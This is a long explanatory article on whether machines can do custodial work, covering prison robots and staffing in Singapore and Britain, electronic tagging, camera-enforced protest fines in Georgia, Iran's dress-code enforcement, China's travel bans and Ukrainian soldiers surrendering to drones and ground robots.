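The robot can't pull apart two men who keep fighting or carry out one who is hurt. Singapore has a specialist unit, SPEAR, for that work. In an article published by Milipol Asia-Pacific, a security trade show, the unit described testing an earlier robot that could spray irritants. During the pandemic, the unit switched from pepper to lemongrass and menthol because it didn't want inmates coughing and sneezing.

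PROTECT arrived as violence was rising. *Prison assaults up, with rise in young inmates, remand prisoners* (Yusof, 2026) reports that the number of inmates aged 16 to 21 grew from 307 to 418 in 2025, and the number of remand prisoners from 1,350 to 1,639. The prison service says both increases contributed to a rise in assaults. It presents the robot as a way for officers to avoid walking straight into a fight, but still describes officers as central to its prisons.

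### What technology companies proposed in Britain

On 8 May 2025, about 30 companies met British justice ministers in London. The attendance list in the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025) includes Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Serco, which runs private prisons. In a session on what the justice system might look like in 2050, suppliers suggested using robots to manage "prisoner movement and containment", driverless vehicles to transport prisoners, and trackers under the skin. The ministry's official summary, *MoJ Innovation Den 2025* (2025), labels these as hypothetical points from suppliers, not suggestions by officials. It also includes a warning that misuse of such technology could have dystopian results that would be hard to reverse.

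The robot proposal has not advanced since. When the ministry invited companies to pitch ideas later that month, it asked for technology to monitor health and behaviour, check identity and compliance, and supervise people outside prison. It received over 90 submissions, and seven companies presented on 1 July. The Ministry of Justice's *Businesses showcase tough justice tech to Government ministers* describes proposals including AI cameras in offenders' homes, a device that smells drugs, and software to reduce paperwork. *Microchip prisoners to track their movements 24/7, tech bosses tell minister* (Tomlinson, 2026) reports that a ministry source told GB News in June 2026 that the May meeting had been a brainstorming exercise and not policy. Lord Timpson, the prisons minister who chaired the meeting, resigned the next month.

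Meanwhile, the Ministry of Justice has worked mainly on prediction and records. In *AI to stop prison violence before it happens*, it announced software that estimates how dangerous a prisoner is, to help staff decide whom to supervise more closely. When asked in Parliament in November 2025 how it was using technology to manage and monitor prisoners, it named a new digital records service, according to Parallel Parliament's *Prisons* (2025).

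Better records would help more than one might expect. Tomlinson reports that English and Welsh prisons freed 179 people by mistake in the year to March 2026. The best known is Hadush Kebatu, a sex offender. Chelmsford prison let him out in October 2025 because of a staff error, not a faulty lock, and police then had to find him. Staff can take days to calculate when a sentence ends, according to the summary of the May meeting, and software could do much of that work.

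### Which prison tasks machines can do

The table sorts the main tasks by what machines do in well-equipped prisons today. Many prisons have much less equipment.

| Task | Machine's part | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Can do it | Look for anyone missing |
| Watching | Does much of it | Decide whether an alarm is real |
| Moving | Helps | Escort prisoners |
| Feeding | Helps | Cook, serve, deal with refusals |
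| Searching | Helps | Pat people down, take cells apart |
| Breaking up fights | Helps | Separate people |
| Medical care | Helps | Examine and treat |
| Preventing suicide | Helps | Get into the cell, talk to the person |
| Removing someone from a cell | Does nothing | All of it |

Counting prisoners is the easiest part of a guard's job to automate. Facial recognition or wrist tags can show where each prisoner is within seconds, though a tag alone can't confirm that the prisoner is wearing it.

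Prisons can sometimes avoid moving inmates. The Singapore Prison Service opened a new video court in March 2026 so that inmates can attend hearings without leaving prison. This removes the need for a van, an escort and a search on return. But an inmate with a broken leg still has to go to hospital with officers beside him.

Machines also do part of the searching. X-ray scanners can find a phone or a packet of drugs inside a prisoner's body, which officers would struggle to do by hand. But someone still has to get the prisoner into the scanner and recover anything it finds.

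**Feeding** prisoners takes fewer guards when they do most of the cooking, serving and cleaning themselves, as they do in many countries. A prison that no longer let prisoners out of their cells to work would need more staff or more machines.

Sensors can help in **preventing suicide** only if somebody is close enough to respond. A person who hangs himself can suffer brain damage within about five minutes. Sensors can already detect breathing and movement from across a room, and in December 2025 the British ministry gave suppliers advance notice of *Life Signs for Approved Premises* (2025), a project for the hostels that house some people after prison. If the nearest officer is ten minutes away, help will usually arrive too late to save the person's life.

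**Removing someone from a cell** is the task furthest beyond current machines. English prisons typically send in three officers with shields and helmets, one to control the head and one for each arm, while a fourth supervises. A robot would have the same trouble restraining people as it does elsewhere, but in a room of perhaps two metres by three, with a prisoner who has had time to block the door and soap the floor.

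### How many officers one post takes

Someone has to fill a round-the-clock post for 24 × 7 = 168 hours a week. An officer with a 39-hour contract who loses eight weeks a year to leave, sickness and training works an average of 39 × 44/52 = 33 hours a week. One post therefore takes

168 / 33 ≈ 5.1 officers,

or five with a little overtime.

Suppose a prison has ten units, each with one officer watching screens and three who can respond to trouble. Filling these 40 posts takes about 204 officers. If software takes over the watching and one person in a central room checks its alarms, the prison has 31 posts and needs about 158 officers. That is 46 fewer officers, a cut of a little under a quarter, but all 30 posts that involve going into cells remain.

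The real saving would be smaller in a prison where the officer who watches a landing also unlocks doors, hands out medicine and notices when somebody has stopped eating. Most of that officer's work would remain even if machines took over the watching.

Sharing the responders would save far more. If each unit has two incidents a day and each takes half an hour, a single team of three could in principle serve all ten units. With the person checking alarms, that makes four posts, or about 20 officers. But the team would be busy for ten hours out of every 24. If incidents happen at random times, about four in ten would start while the team was elsewhere, and in a riot nearly all of them would.

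This suggests that a machine like PROTECT could eventually save more labour than any camera. If it settled half of the incidents before anyone had to go in, which nobody has yet shown it can do, only about two in ten of the rest would happen while the team was busy.

### What happens when guards don't turn up

In February 2025 officers walked out of most of New York State's 42 prisons without their union's approval. They complained of staff shortages, forced overtime and a law that limits solitary confinement. The strike lasted 22 days. Governor Kathy Hochul sent in thousands of National Guard soldiers, and the state dismissed more than 2,000 officers who refused to return. Thousands of soldiers were still working in the prisons months later.

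The locks held, and there was no mass escape. Prisoners spent most of the day in their cells, visits stopped, and prisons cut back or delayed classes and much medical care. Several prisoners died during the strike, and prosecutors later charged officers who had stayed on duty with beating one of those prisoners to death. A state can therefore confine people for a few weeks with far fewer trained guards if it accepts that prisoners will be treated worse. During this strike, however, the state still needed thousands of substitutes, drawn from another uniformed force that followed orders.

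The same problem is developing more slowly in England and Wales. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a House of Lords committee told Lord Timpson that the committee was "deeply concerned about staffing within our prisons" and raised the situation of officers recruited from overseas.

If a state keeps no guards inside a prison for years, someone else may take control of it. At Tocorón prison in Venezuela, the authorities guarded the outside while a gang, Tren de Aragua, ran the inside. The prison had a swimming pool, a small zoo and a nightclub. In September 2023 the government sent 11,000 soldiers and police to retake it, but the gang's leader had already left. Cameras would have let officials see what was happening inside, but officials would still have needed people to go in and stop it.

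### Electronic tags as detention at home

A government can also hold people without a prison, by fitting them with an electronic tag and ordering them to stay at home. On 30 June 2026, 27,847 people in England and Wales were being monitored electronically, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026). Most wear the tag on an ankle. The simplest kind uses a radio signal to check that the wearer is at home during a curfew. Some tags also use GPS to track the wearer everywhere, and others measure alcohol in sweat. Some people on immigration bail instead carry a device that periodically checks their identity.

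None of these devices physically stops anyone from leaving. A GPS tag shows only where someone is, so an organiser under curfew can keep organising by phone or in person at home unless the government takes further steps to prevent it.

The best recent evidence on how tagging works in practice is *Electronic monitoring* (July 2026), a report on the system in England and Wales by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

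| Stage | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Fitting the tag | 62% of adults tagged within the standard two attempts in early 2026, up from 45% in 2025 |
| People with no tag | About 8,900 active orders without one, or 24% of the total; some were records left open by mistake |
| Alerts | Between 530,000 and 3 million a year; software errors caused 3–10% |
| Reports to officials | 10–50% of alerts led to one |
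| Outcomes | Recorded for 20–27% of those reports; nearly half were "no further action" |

The prison service doesn't routinely report what share of tag wearers break their conditions, so the number of alerts is the closest substitute for a reliable breach rate. Based on the 28,700 people tagged in March, there are between 18 and 105 alerts per person a year, many of which turn out to be harmless. Staff have to review every alert, and if each took five minutes, that alone would occupy between 26 and 146 full-time people at 33 hours a week.

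Tagging still uses much less labour than prison. It costs about £4,900 per person a year, excluding police and court time, compared with more than £50,000 for a prison place. It also seems to change behaviour. The auditors cite evaluations in which people with radio tags had reoffending rates eight to 11 percentage points lower than similar people without tags, depending on the sentence. There is less evidence on what happens after the tag comes off. GPS records also save some police work because they can rule out suspects. One scheme for thieves and burglars avoided an estimated 16,000 arrests.

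Pandian (2026) argues in *The UK's Sentencing Act Leaves the Door Open for Big Tech* that technology like this expands punishment instead of just moving it out of prison. She cites American research that cheap monitoring draws in low-risk people whom nobody would otherwise have watched. The British government answers that its prisons are nearly full and that tags keep people out of them. Tagging can expand punishment for some wearers and keep others out of prison. A repressive government would have an obvious reason to tag people it had no cells for, but it would also receive their alerts, which at the English and Welsh rate would number between 18 and 105 million a year for a million wearers.

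### Who comes when the alarm sounds

Serco runs the monitoring centre in England and Wales, and its staff report possible breaches to the responsible agency. The police handle people on court bail, probation officers handle released prisoners and people serving community sentences, and the Home Office handles immigration cases.

The response to a breach isn't necessarily quick. Serco counts breaches over a 24-hour period that ends just before seven in the morning. It has until ten o'clock to send a first notice and until noon the following day to send the details, so the deadline for the details falls between 29 and 53 hours after the breach. Serco took an average of less than 20 hours in February 2026. Fewer than 100 people considered especially dangerous get a faster response. After Serco reports a breach, the police and probation service have no general deadline to act, and nobody collects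 figures on how often they do.

Staff shortages are part of the reason. The probation service was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026, and probation officers and police told the auditors that they often couldn't respond promptly. The police added that courts frequently let people who had broken bail go home on the same conditions. The government nevertheless expects to tag up to 22,000 more people a year from 2027. The prison service is developing a tool that would alert wearers when they break a condition, so that they can correct it before anyone has to come. That could work well for someone who has lost track of time, but not for someone who has decided to leave.

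In Lubbock, Felix Delarosa's alleged tampering with his monitor led to a standoff with a SWAT team. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was under house arrest in Moscow and wearing an electronic tag when he left for a protest on 30 December 2014. Police had to detain him on the way and take him home. Six days later he announced that he had cut the tag off.

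## Fines and bans issued by camera in Georgia and Iran

An electronic tag depends on officers to respond when the wearer ignores it. A fine seems to need even fewer people, because a government can identify someone by camera, send a text message and have a bank hand over the money. A fine takes property and leaves the person free, so it is neither destructive nor custodial coercion. But if fines kept enough people off the streets, a government would have far fewer people to arrest and guard.

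Georgia, a country of 3.7 million people in the Caucasus, relied heavily on fines against protesters for most of 2025 and then switched to detention. Iran has used similar methods to enforce its dress code for women.

### How the fines worked in Tbilisi

On 28 November 2024 Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze suspended Georgia's talks on joining the European Union until 2028. His party, Georgian Dream, had just won an election that the opposition called rigged. Tens of thousands of people gathered outside parliament in Tbilisi, and protesters blocked Rustaveli Avenue night after night. AlgorithmWatch's *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation of the cameras around parliament, reports that police used water cannon and rubber bullets, beat protesters, and detained at least 486 people by the end of December, but the crowds kept returning.

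That December, parliament raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 to 5,000 lari (about $1,800). The News International's *Georgia cracks down on pro-EU protests with crippling fines* puts the average monthly salary at about $740, so one fine cost nearly two and a half months' pay.

The police no longer had to confront anyone on the spot. Tinatin Shkubuliani told the Caucasus news site OC Media that she had walked on the closed avenue for about five minutes and had videos of officers leaving as soon as protesters blocked it. Police later fined her 5,000 lari, telling her that street cameras had recorded her.

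Since 2013, Georgia's interior ministry has bought facial-recognition software called Polyface from a Moscow company, Papillon, to compare faces with photographs from the civil registry. AlgorithmWatch used footage, contracts and the software's documentation to identify three ways the ministry may use it. A camera can scan a crowd by itself, pausing on each face for a few seconds, or an operator can zoom in on one person. The software can also alert staff when somebody on a watch list appears. Only 30 operators could use the system at once until 2025, when the ministry removed the limit. Democracy Research Institute's *Biometric Surveillance and Tracking in Georgia* (2026) counts 9,822 ministry cameras nationwide, about a quarter of which read number plates.

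In March 2025 a court phoned a lecturer whom AlgorithmWatch calls Nino about a protest two and a half months earlier. She went to the hearing on her own and saw footage of herself crossing the road. The court fined her 5,000 lari but never sent her the ticket, and five months later her bank accounts were frozen. No officer had touched her. She raised the money from friends and supporters in half an hour, but stopped going to the nightly protests because she didn't want to ask them again.

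A remote penalty like this works on someone who has a bank account, a licence or a job within the state's reach, and who would rather pay than resist. Its effect weakens as the debt grows. Two fines use up the savings of a protester who has 10,000 lari, and further fines only add to a debt she can't pay. AP's *A Russia-like crackdown in Georgia is targeting protesters, rights activists* reports that Gota Chanturia, a civics teacher, had about $102,000 in fines by early October 2025 and was still attending protests almost daily. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia repressive laws effectively criminalize peaceful protests* (2025) reports that by December his fines totalled 365,000 lari (about $135,200) for 73 alleged road blockings.

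### How many fines, and how many people paid

Estimates of the total vary widely. The Georgian Young Lawyers' Association (GYLA), which has provided legal help to protesters, counted more than 600,000 lari in fines by 7 February 2025 and 2 million by 18 March, according to InterPressNews' *GYLA* and OC Media. At 5,000 lari each, those sums equal about 120 and 400 fines. An opposition party, For Georgia, put the total for January alone at over $6.5 million, or about 3,600 fines. GYLA may have known of only some cases, but the party's figure looks too high because it would mean that nearly half of a year's cases came in one month.

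The figure for the whole year comes from Georgia's Public Defender, the state ombudsman. Batumelebi's *Four Highlights from the Ombudsman’s Annual Report on Rights Violations in Georgia* (2026) reports that police recorded 8,200 alleged violations of the assembly rules by 4,070 people between November 2024 and October 2025. If every one had led to a fine of 5,000 lari, the total would have been

8,200 × 5,000 = 41 million lari,

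or about $15 million. The real total was probably lower, since some cases ended in warnings or detention.

Nobody appears to have published how much the state collected from these fines. The government has refused to release full data on protest fines and detentions, according to Amnesty International's *Anatomy of Repression*. Some fines clearly remained unpaid a year later. Caucasian Knot reported that on 5 February 2026 at least 20 activists said banks had frozen their accounts at the request of the National Bureau of Enforcement. According to OC Media's *Bank accounts seized from over 12 Georgian protesters*, they each owed a further 350 lari for late payment.

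Some of them said nobody had told them about the fines, and others had filed appeals, which should have halted collection. In InterPressNews' *The Georgian Young Lawyers’ Association has issued a statement regarding the seizure*, GYLA points out that people might have paid on time if the authorities had notified them properly. Late notices also weaken a fine as a deterrent, because people who don't know that Monday's protest has cost them 5,000 lari may well return on Tuesday. But some protesters told AlgorithmWatch that they dreaded fines for protests they had attended long before.

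Other people resisted. The opposition coalition Strong Georgia offered help with appeals and said it wanted to cause the government "serious bureaucratic problems", according to InterPressNews' *Ana Natvlishvili on fines*. A winemaker with three fines began routing his money through somebody else's account. Solidarity funds paid many of the early fines until March 2025, when the authorities froze the accounts of five such funds and other initiatives, according to Civil.ge's *Repression in Numbers*. Nino said far fewer people came out after that.

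Freezing the funds may have had more effect than any individual fine. A fund that insures thousands of protesters keeps its money in a few accounts, so the state can remove everyone's protection with a few orders to banks. Georgia still uses this method against organisations. Human Rights Watch's *Georgia* (2026), published on 4 December, accuses the authorities of freezing accounts to cripple independent civil society groups.

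### Why Georgia turned to detention

Parliament toughened the penalties in stages. The table is based on two Civil.ge articles, *Georgian Dream Adopts Harsher Penalties For Protest Offenses* and *Failure to Pay Protest Fines to Lead to Detention for Repeat Acts*, and, for the last change, on Human Rights Watch's *Georgia police arbitrarily detain peaceful protesters* (2026).

| Change | Penalty |
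|---|---|
| Before December 2024 | 500 lari for blocking a road |
| December 2024 | 5,000 lari for a first offence |
| July 2025 | Detention for people who reoffend with a fine unpaid |
| October 2025 | Up to 15 days' detention for a first offence (20 for organisers); up to a year in prison for a second |
| December 2025 | Similar penalties for protesting on pavements without notice or against police instructions |

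In InterPressNews' *Prime Minister*, Kobakhidze argues that fifty people have no right to block a street used by everyone else, that fines had not stopped them, and that detention would. He was right that fines had not cleared the avenue, which protesters had blocked for more than 320 nights. But the government also had another motive for detaining people. On 4 October, the day of local elections, some protesters had tried to enter the presidential palace, and officials called it an attempted coup. The government might have brought in detention after that even if every fine had been paid.

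The police arrested 14 people over the first rally under the new law, on 18 October. Civil.ge's *Court Sends Demonstrators to Detention as Police Round Up More* lists nine people who were given between four and 14 days in detention. One was Saba Khomeriki, a computer engineer. *Tbilisi Protesters Persist Amid Arrests and Fines* reports that his bank accounts were already frozen and that he owed 85,000 lari in fines, which he refused to pay. The court gave him eight days. Protesters blocked the avenue again the next night.

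Kobakhidze later said that 100 to 200 people were protesting on the pavement and that police detained about 25 a day. The nine sentences from October average a little under eight days. At that rate, about

25 × 7.7 ≈ 190

people would have been in detention at any time, roughly as many as he said were on the pavement. Either new people kept coming, or people returned as soon as they got out, or he exaggerated the arrests. The calculation also shows how much custody depends on the size of the crowd. Detaining 25 people a day would take eight days to get through a crowd of 200 and more than a year to get through 10,000.

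Cameras were still used to identify people after the change. Amnesty International reports that on 17 December 2025 they identified Sandro Megrelishvili standing on a largely empty pavement on Rustaveli Avenue. He learned of the accusation when a court summoned him, and in January he received four days' detention. In Moscow, detention can follow identification much sooner. The Sfera system compares faces in the metro with a watch list and alerts the police, and officers have used it to stop and detain activists and journalists on their way through stations.

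There is no full count of protest arrests in Georgia since October 2025. Amnesty International cites official statistics showing that courts used administrative detention 27% more in 2025 than in 2024, but these include cases unrelated to protests. The authorities also still fine protesters. In July 2026 police detained ten people at a rally near the Tbilisi city assembly, and a judge fined one of them 5,000 lari, according to Georgia Today's *Activist Vaso Beridze fined GEL 5,000 over Tbilisi City Assembly rally* (2026).

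### Whether the fines shrank the crowds

The protests are smaller than in December 2024, when local media described them as the largest since independence. Nobody seems to have kept a regular count. Kobakhidze's estimate of 100 to 200 suits a government that wants to portray its opponents as a tiny minority. AlgorithmWatch, which is sympathetic to the protesters, wrote in mid-2026 that hundreds, if not thousands, still gathered every evening. InterPressNews' *Ombudsman's 2025 report* attributes a fall in protest arrests after 2024 largely to smaller demonstrations.

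AlgorithmWatch concludes that surveillance and fines broke the movement where violence had failed. Its interviews show that surveillance and fines led some people to stop protesting, but not how many. Protests usually shrink over a year anyway, and Georgians also risked beatings, long prison sentences and losing their jobs. The interviewees had different reasons for stopping. Nino stopped because of the money. Shako, a civil servant with three young children, did so after blocking the road became a crime, because he feared that the police would take him away from his children. The cameras mattered to him because they made arrest more likely.

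The fines probably drove away many people with moderate savings and moderate commitment. Those who remained were harder to deter, and the government turned to detaining them. Protesters were still outside parliament on 3 December 2026, the 736th consecutive day of protest. Caucasian Knot reported that they congratulated four newly released political prisoners.

### Text warnings and impounded cars in Iran

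Iran had a strong reason to enforce its dress code from a distance. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and her death set off months of protests across the country. In April 2023, the police began using cameras to identify women who left their hair uncovered, especially in cars. A number plate can be traced to the car's registered owner, and a car is valuable and hard to hide.

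The owner first received a warning by text message. After further violations, another message ordered the owner not to drive the car for a set period, and police could eventually impound it. In June 2023 the police announced that in the first two months they had sent almost a million warnings and 133,174 orders to stop driving, impounded 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 people to the courts. That is about one car impounded for every 500 warnings. The figures don't show how many women covered their hair afterwards or how many owners left their cars at home, so the low rate of impoundment doesn't prove that the system was efficient.

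The UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Iran described a more elaborate system in March 2025. Police and approved members of the public could use a phone app called Nazer to report a car carrying an uncovered woman by entering its number plate, the place and the time. The app alerted the police and triggered a text to the owner. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to cover women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. They also flew drones over Tehran and southern Iran to look for uncovered women, and installed facial recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

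The car often belonged to someone other than the woman in it. A father could lose his car because of his daughter, or a taxi driver because of his passenger, which gave him a reason to make her cover her hair. Police also closed cafés and shops that served uncovered women. By threatening their cars and licences, the state got car and business owners to do some of the police's work.

Iran still needed officers to enforce its dress code. In April 2024 the police sent large numbers of patrols back onto the streets in a campaign called Noor. That July, officers in the northern province of Mazandaran tried to stop a car that was under an impoundment order, reportedly over the dress code. When the driver didn't stop, they opened fire, and a bullet left 31-year-old Arezoo Badri unable to walk.

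Iran never achieved general compliance with its dress code. It put a harsher dress-code law on hold in December 2024, fearing unrest, and through 2025 many women in Tehran and other cities went uncovered. In October 2025 a Tehran official announced plans to use 80,000 volunteers to enforce the code. Cameras and texts had made it easier to penalize women who disobeyed, but so many did that the police could not follow up every case. When protests threatened the government itself in January 2026, its forces killed large numbers of protesters.

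### When people stop paying

If someone ignores a fine, the state can take money from their bank account without sending anyone. It can also cancel a licence or have their employer dismiss them. After that, it has to seize physical property. A tow-truck driver has to remove the car, and bailiffs have to enter the flat and carry out the furniture. If the debtor has nothing worth taking, the state can write off the debt or detain the person.

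The people who seize goods can refuse, just as soldiers can. In early 2022 truckers protesting against Covid rules blocked the centre of Ottawa for three weeks. Many local towing companies would not remove the trucks, some because truckers were their customers. The Canadian government used emergency powers to compel the companies to help, and had banks freeze more than 200 accounts. Some protesters left, perhaps partly because of the frozen accounts, but police still had to clear the streets over a weekend and made nearly 200 arrests.

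People with frozen accounts in Georgia and Canada could still get by in many ways, such as paying cash or having friends buy their groceries. A state that controlled every payment and every journey could make refusal much harder. Someone who couldn't buy food, rent a room or board a train might soon report to a police station, so the police would seldom have to fetch anyone. Chinese courts already bar people who ignore their judgments from buying tickets for flights and high-speed trains. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets, and they said that some 3.5 million people and companies had met their obligations because of such restrictions.

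The best evidence for this argument comes from the Chinese province of Henan. In April 2022, several rural banks there stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. That June, depositors planning to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, found that their health codes had turned red. The code was displayed in a phone app and showed whether someone might be carrying Covid. People needed a green code to take a train or enter most public buildings, and a red one could lead to quarantine. City investigators later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors who posed no known health risk. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a picture of one of the city's location codes.

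A handful of officials had obstructed more than a thousand people, most of them before they set out, which was faster than any fine in Tbilisi. But the code worked only because guards, station staff and volunteers all over China were checking phones for the pandemic. Automatic gates could replace many of them, though people can climb over an unattended gate. Travel bans also work best on people who have to travel. The depositors came from many provinces, whereas many people in Tbilisi can walk to Rustaveli Avenue.

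The red codes caused a national scandal because people had accepted the app as a health measure. The city punished five officials. The depositors tried again, and on 10 July 2022 about a thousand of them reached Zhengzhou and gathered outside a branch of the central bank. Uniformed police stood by while men in plain white shirts rushed the crowd, beat people and dragged them onto buses. The next day the authorities announced they would start repaying the smaller deposits.

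## Robots that take prisoners and hold ground in Ukraine

Russian soldiers in Ukraine have obeyed machines more readily than the depositors in Zhengzhou did, because the machines could kill them. Some have surrendered to flying drones since 2022, and others to ground robots since 2025. Ground robots are small tracked or wheeled vehicles that carry supplies, explosives or a machine gun. One armed robot kept Russian troops out of a position for 45 days. These cases are the best evidence so far that machines can do custodial work.

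Most of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian military and DevDroid, a Ukrainian company that makes armed robots. Both have reasons to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. NC13, the ground-robot unit behind the best-known cases, for example, has had to raise part of its money through crowdfunding.

### Surrenders to flying drones

A Russian soldier's surrender to a drone in 2022 drew wide attention, and such surrenders became common enough for Ukraine to organise them. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes a programme called "I Want to Live", under which a soldier could text to make an appointment, leave the front line, wait for a drone and follow it with his hands up. Ukraine also published a video explaining what to do.

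More than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian drone units in the winter of 2025–26, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter*. The number comes from the Ukrainian side, and no one else seems to have checked it. In several cases, drone pilots kept the men in view and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until soldiers on the ground could take them into custody.

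That winter, a Ukrainian battalion used an FPV drone, a small aircraft whose pilot steers by watching its camera feed, to find four Russians in a dugout. After the Ukrainians shelled the dugout, the four came out and followed orders from a loudspeaker on the drone. A Russian drone hit them on the way, and only two survived. *Our drone took prisoners — a Russian one killed them* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, presents the strike as a deliberate attack on surrendering men. The Russian pilot may instead have taken them for Ukrainians. The Ukrainian pilot could do little to protect his prisoners, whereas guards on foot could at least have hurried them under cover or shot at the drone.

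### Surrenders to ground robots

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian troops in Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots. *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender* (Hubina, 2025) reported this as a first in history. The brigade's operators had attacked Russian shelters with flying drones and robots carrying anti-tank mines. As another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the men inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and the Ukrainians read the message through a drone's camera. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* says flying drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them into custody.

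Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that Ukrainian infantry entered the position only after the surrender, once the treeline was clear. Ground robots frightened the Russian troops, and flying drones escorted them. The whole account rests on the brigade's statement and video. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025) notes that the brigade didn't say when the operation took place.

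In January 2026 DevDroid released a video of three Russians surrendering to one of its robots, a Droid TW-7.62 armed with a machine gun. They came up one at a time, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the machine autonomous, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes the same model as remotely operated. Both descriptions may be partly right, since DevDroid says that a larger model can do some of its own driving. Neither account suggests that software decided whether to shoot the men. UNITED24 Media lists the incident among those in which operators watched over prisoners until ground forces arrived.

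The largest group of prisoners came from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near the town of Lyman between March and October 2026. General Andrii Biletskyi, whose 3rd Army Corps carried it out, said his troops captured more than 250 Russians in the operation's third phase and inflicted over 2,000 losses (Revishvili, 2026, *Must-read*). The corps used old, remote-controlled armoured personnel carriers packed with explosives to break into Russian strongholds. It also dropped ground robots from large drones more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines.

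Human soldiers handled the prisoners. A video from the corps shows Ukrainian soldiers closely guarding dozens of Russians as they walk through a forest in single file, then lining them up for a roll call. CNN could not verify the video or the number of prisoners (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026, *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*). But prominent Russian military bloggers helped confirm the surrenders by complaining about the command failures and supply shortages behind them. Some prisoners said they had been eating bark and grass and drinking from puddles, so hunger may have contributed as much as the robots to their surrender.

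### How a person surrenders to a machine

To bring about this kind of surrender, the attackers first make every other choice look worse. They use a camera to find the men, then shell their shelter or blow up the one next to it. The men have to believe that they will die if they stay and live if they come out. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only with this sort of assurance, because someone who expects to be shot either way may as well fight. Arranging the surrender by text message helps provide that assurance.

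The men then have to make themselves understood. A robot with a camera but no microphone can't pick up shouts from a cellar, which may be why the men in Kharkiv region used cardboard. Next they disarm. Having them approach one at a time lets the operator watch each man's hands, but a camera can't show a grenade hidden under a jacket. Finally they walk to the other side's lines, sometimes for kilometres, through an area where either army may fire on them. Small drones can usually fly for less than an hour, so another may have to take over on a long walk. Soldiers at the far end search the men and tie their hands.

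In Lubbock, officers had to take hold of Felix Delarosa. A soldier surrendering to a drone does most of the physical work of capture himself, because he puts down his weapon, keeps his hands in view and walks without being carried. The drone threatens him, directs him and watches him.

This custody lasts only as long as the prisoner cooperates, and a man with a broken leg can't follow a drone even if he wants to. If a prisoner runs into the trees, a guard could tackle him, but the pilot can only kill him or let him go. International law forbids attacking someone who has clearly surrendered unless he tries to escape. Killing him would still defeat much of the purpose, since Ukraine wants prisoners to exchange for its own captured soldiers.

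Ground robots can carry prisoners who can't safely walk. In January 2026 Ukraine's security service used a DevDroid robot to carry a captured Russian from the front to another group of its fighters, according to the manufacturer's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026). Ukrainian forces had already captured him, so the robot replaced only the escorts, but it spared them from crossing open ground under Russian drones. The Third Geneva Convention obliges captors to move prisoners out of danger as soon as possible and to put a commissioned officer in charge of every prisoner-of-war camp.

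These surrenders are weak evidence of how people who don't want to be caught would respond to a robot. A starving soldier in a shelled dugout gains food and safety by giving himself up, while someone resisting arrest at home usually expects to be worse off if he does. The videos also leave out the soldiers who saw a robot coming and shot at it, ran away or stayed underground. We don't know how many did, so we can't say how often the threat works.

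### Positions taken without infantry

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that unmanned machines alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, that the Russians there had surrendered, and that Ukraine had lost nobody. He didn't name the operation. 404 Media suggests he meant a December 2025 assault north of Kharkiv by the Khartiia brigade, which used about 50 flying drones and an unknown number of ground robots. But nobody reported any surrenders in that assault, so the operation that the 3rd Assault Brigade announced in July 2025 fits his description better.

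Outside evidence for the Khartiia assault is somewhat better because the Wall Street Journal watched footage of it, although Ukraine supplied the footage. Russian FPV drones attacked the ground robots and nearly destroyed one, which fired back at the Russian line with its machine gun. After the machines had removed the defenders, the brigade still sent in soldiers to secure and occupy the position, where they found Russian corpses.

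Other robot attacks have failed. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, November 2026) reported that Russian drones had defeated a large attack by ground robots. Axe thought the defeat wouldn't matter much, because Ukraine is building these machines by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. An army can repeat such an attack far more easily than one that killed 28 of its soldiers.

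The first two robots NC13 dropped behind Russian lines were also lost when the Russians noticed them moving and opened fire. Two more reached a Russian staging area the same day and destroyed it. NC13's commander puts the success rate of such missions at about 80% in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's 3rd Corps makes history by dropping combat robots behind Russian lines*. These missions kill people and block roads far from any Ukrainian infantry, so no soldiers are there to take over the ground.

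Ukraine retook about 34 square miles (88 square kilometres) over the whole of Operation Vivaldi, according to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026). Axe calls it a classic combined-arms operation "with a robotic twist". Infantry, artillery, armour and aircraft support one another in such operations, so Vivaldi doesn't show that robots could have retaken the land by themselves.

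### The robot that held a position for 45 days

In 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade used a single robot, a Droid TW 12.7, to defend a road junction. It runs on tracks, weighs 500–600 kilograms and carries an M2 Browning heavy machine gun. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) reports that the robot stopped every Russian attempt to break through over 45 days, and that the Ukrainians lost nobody.

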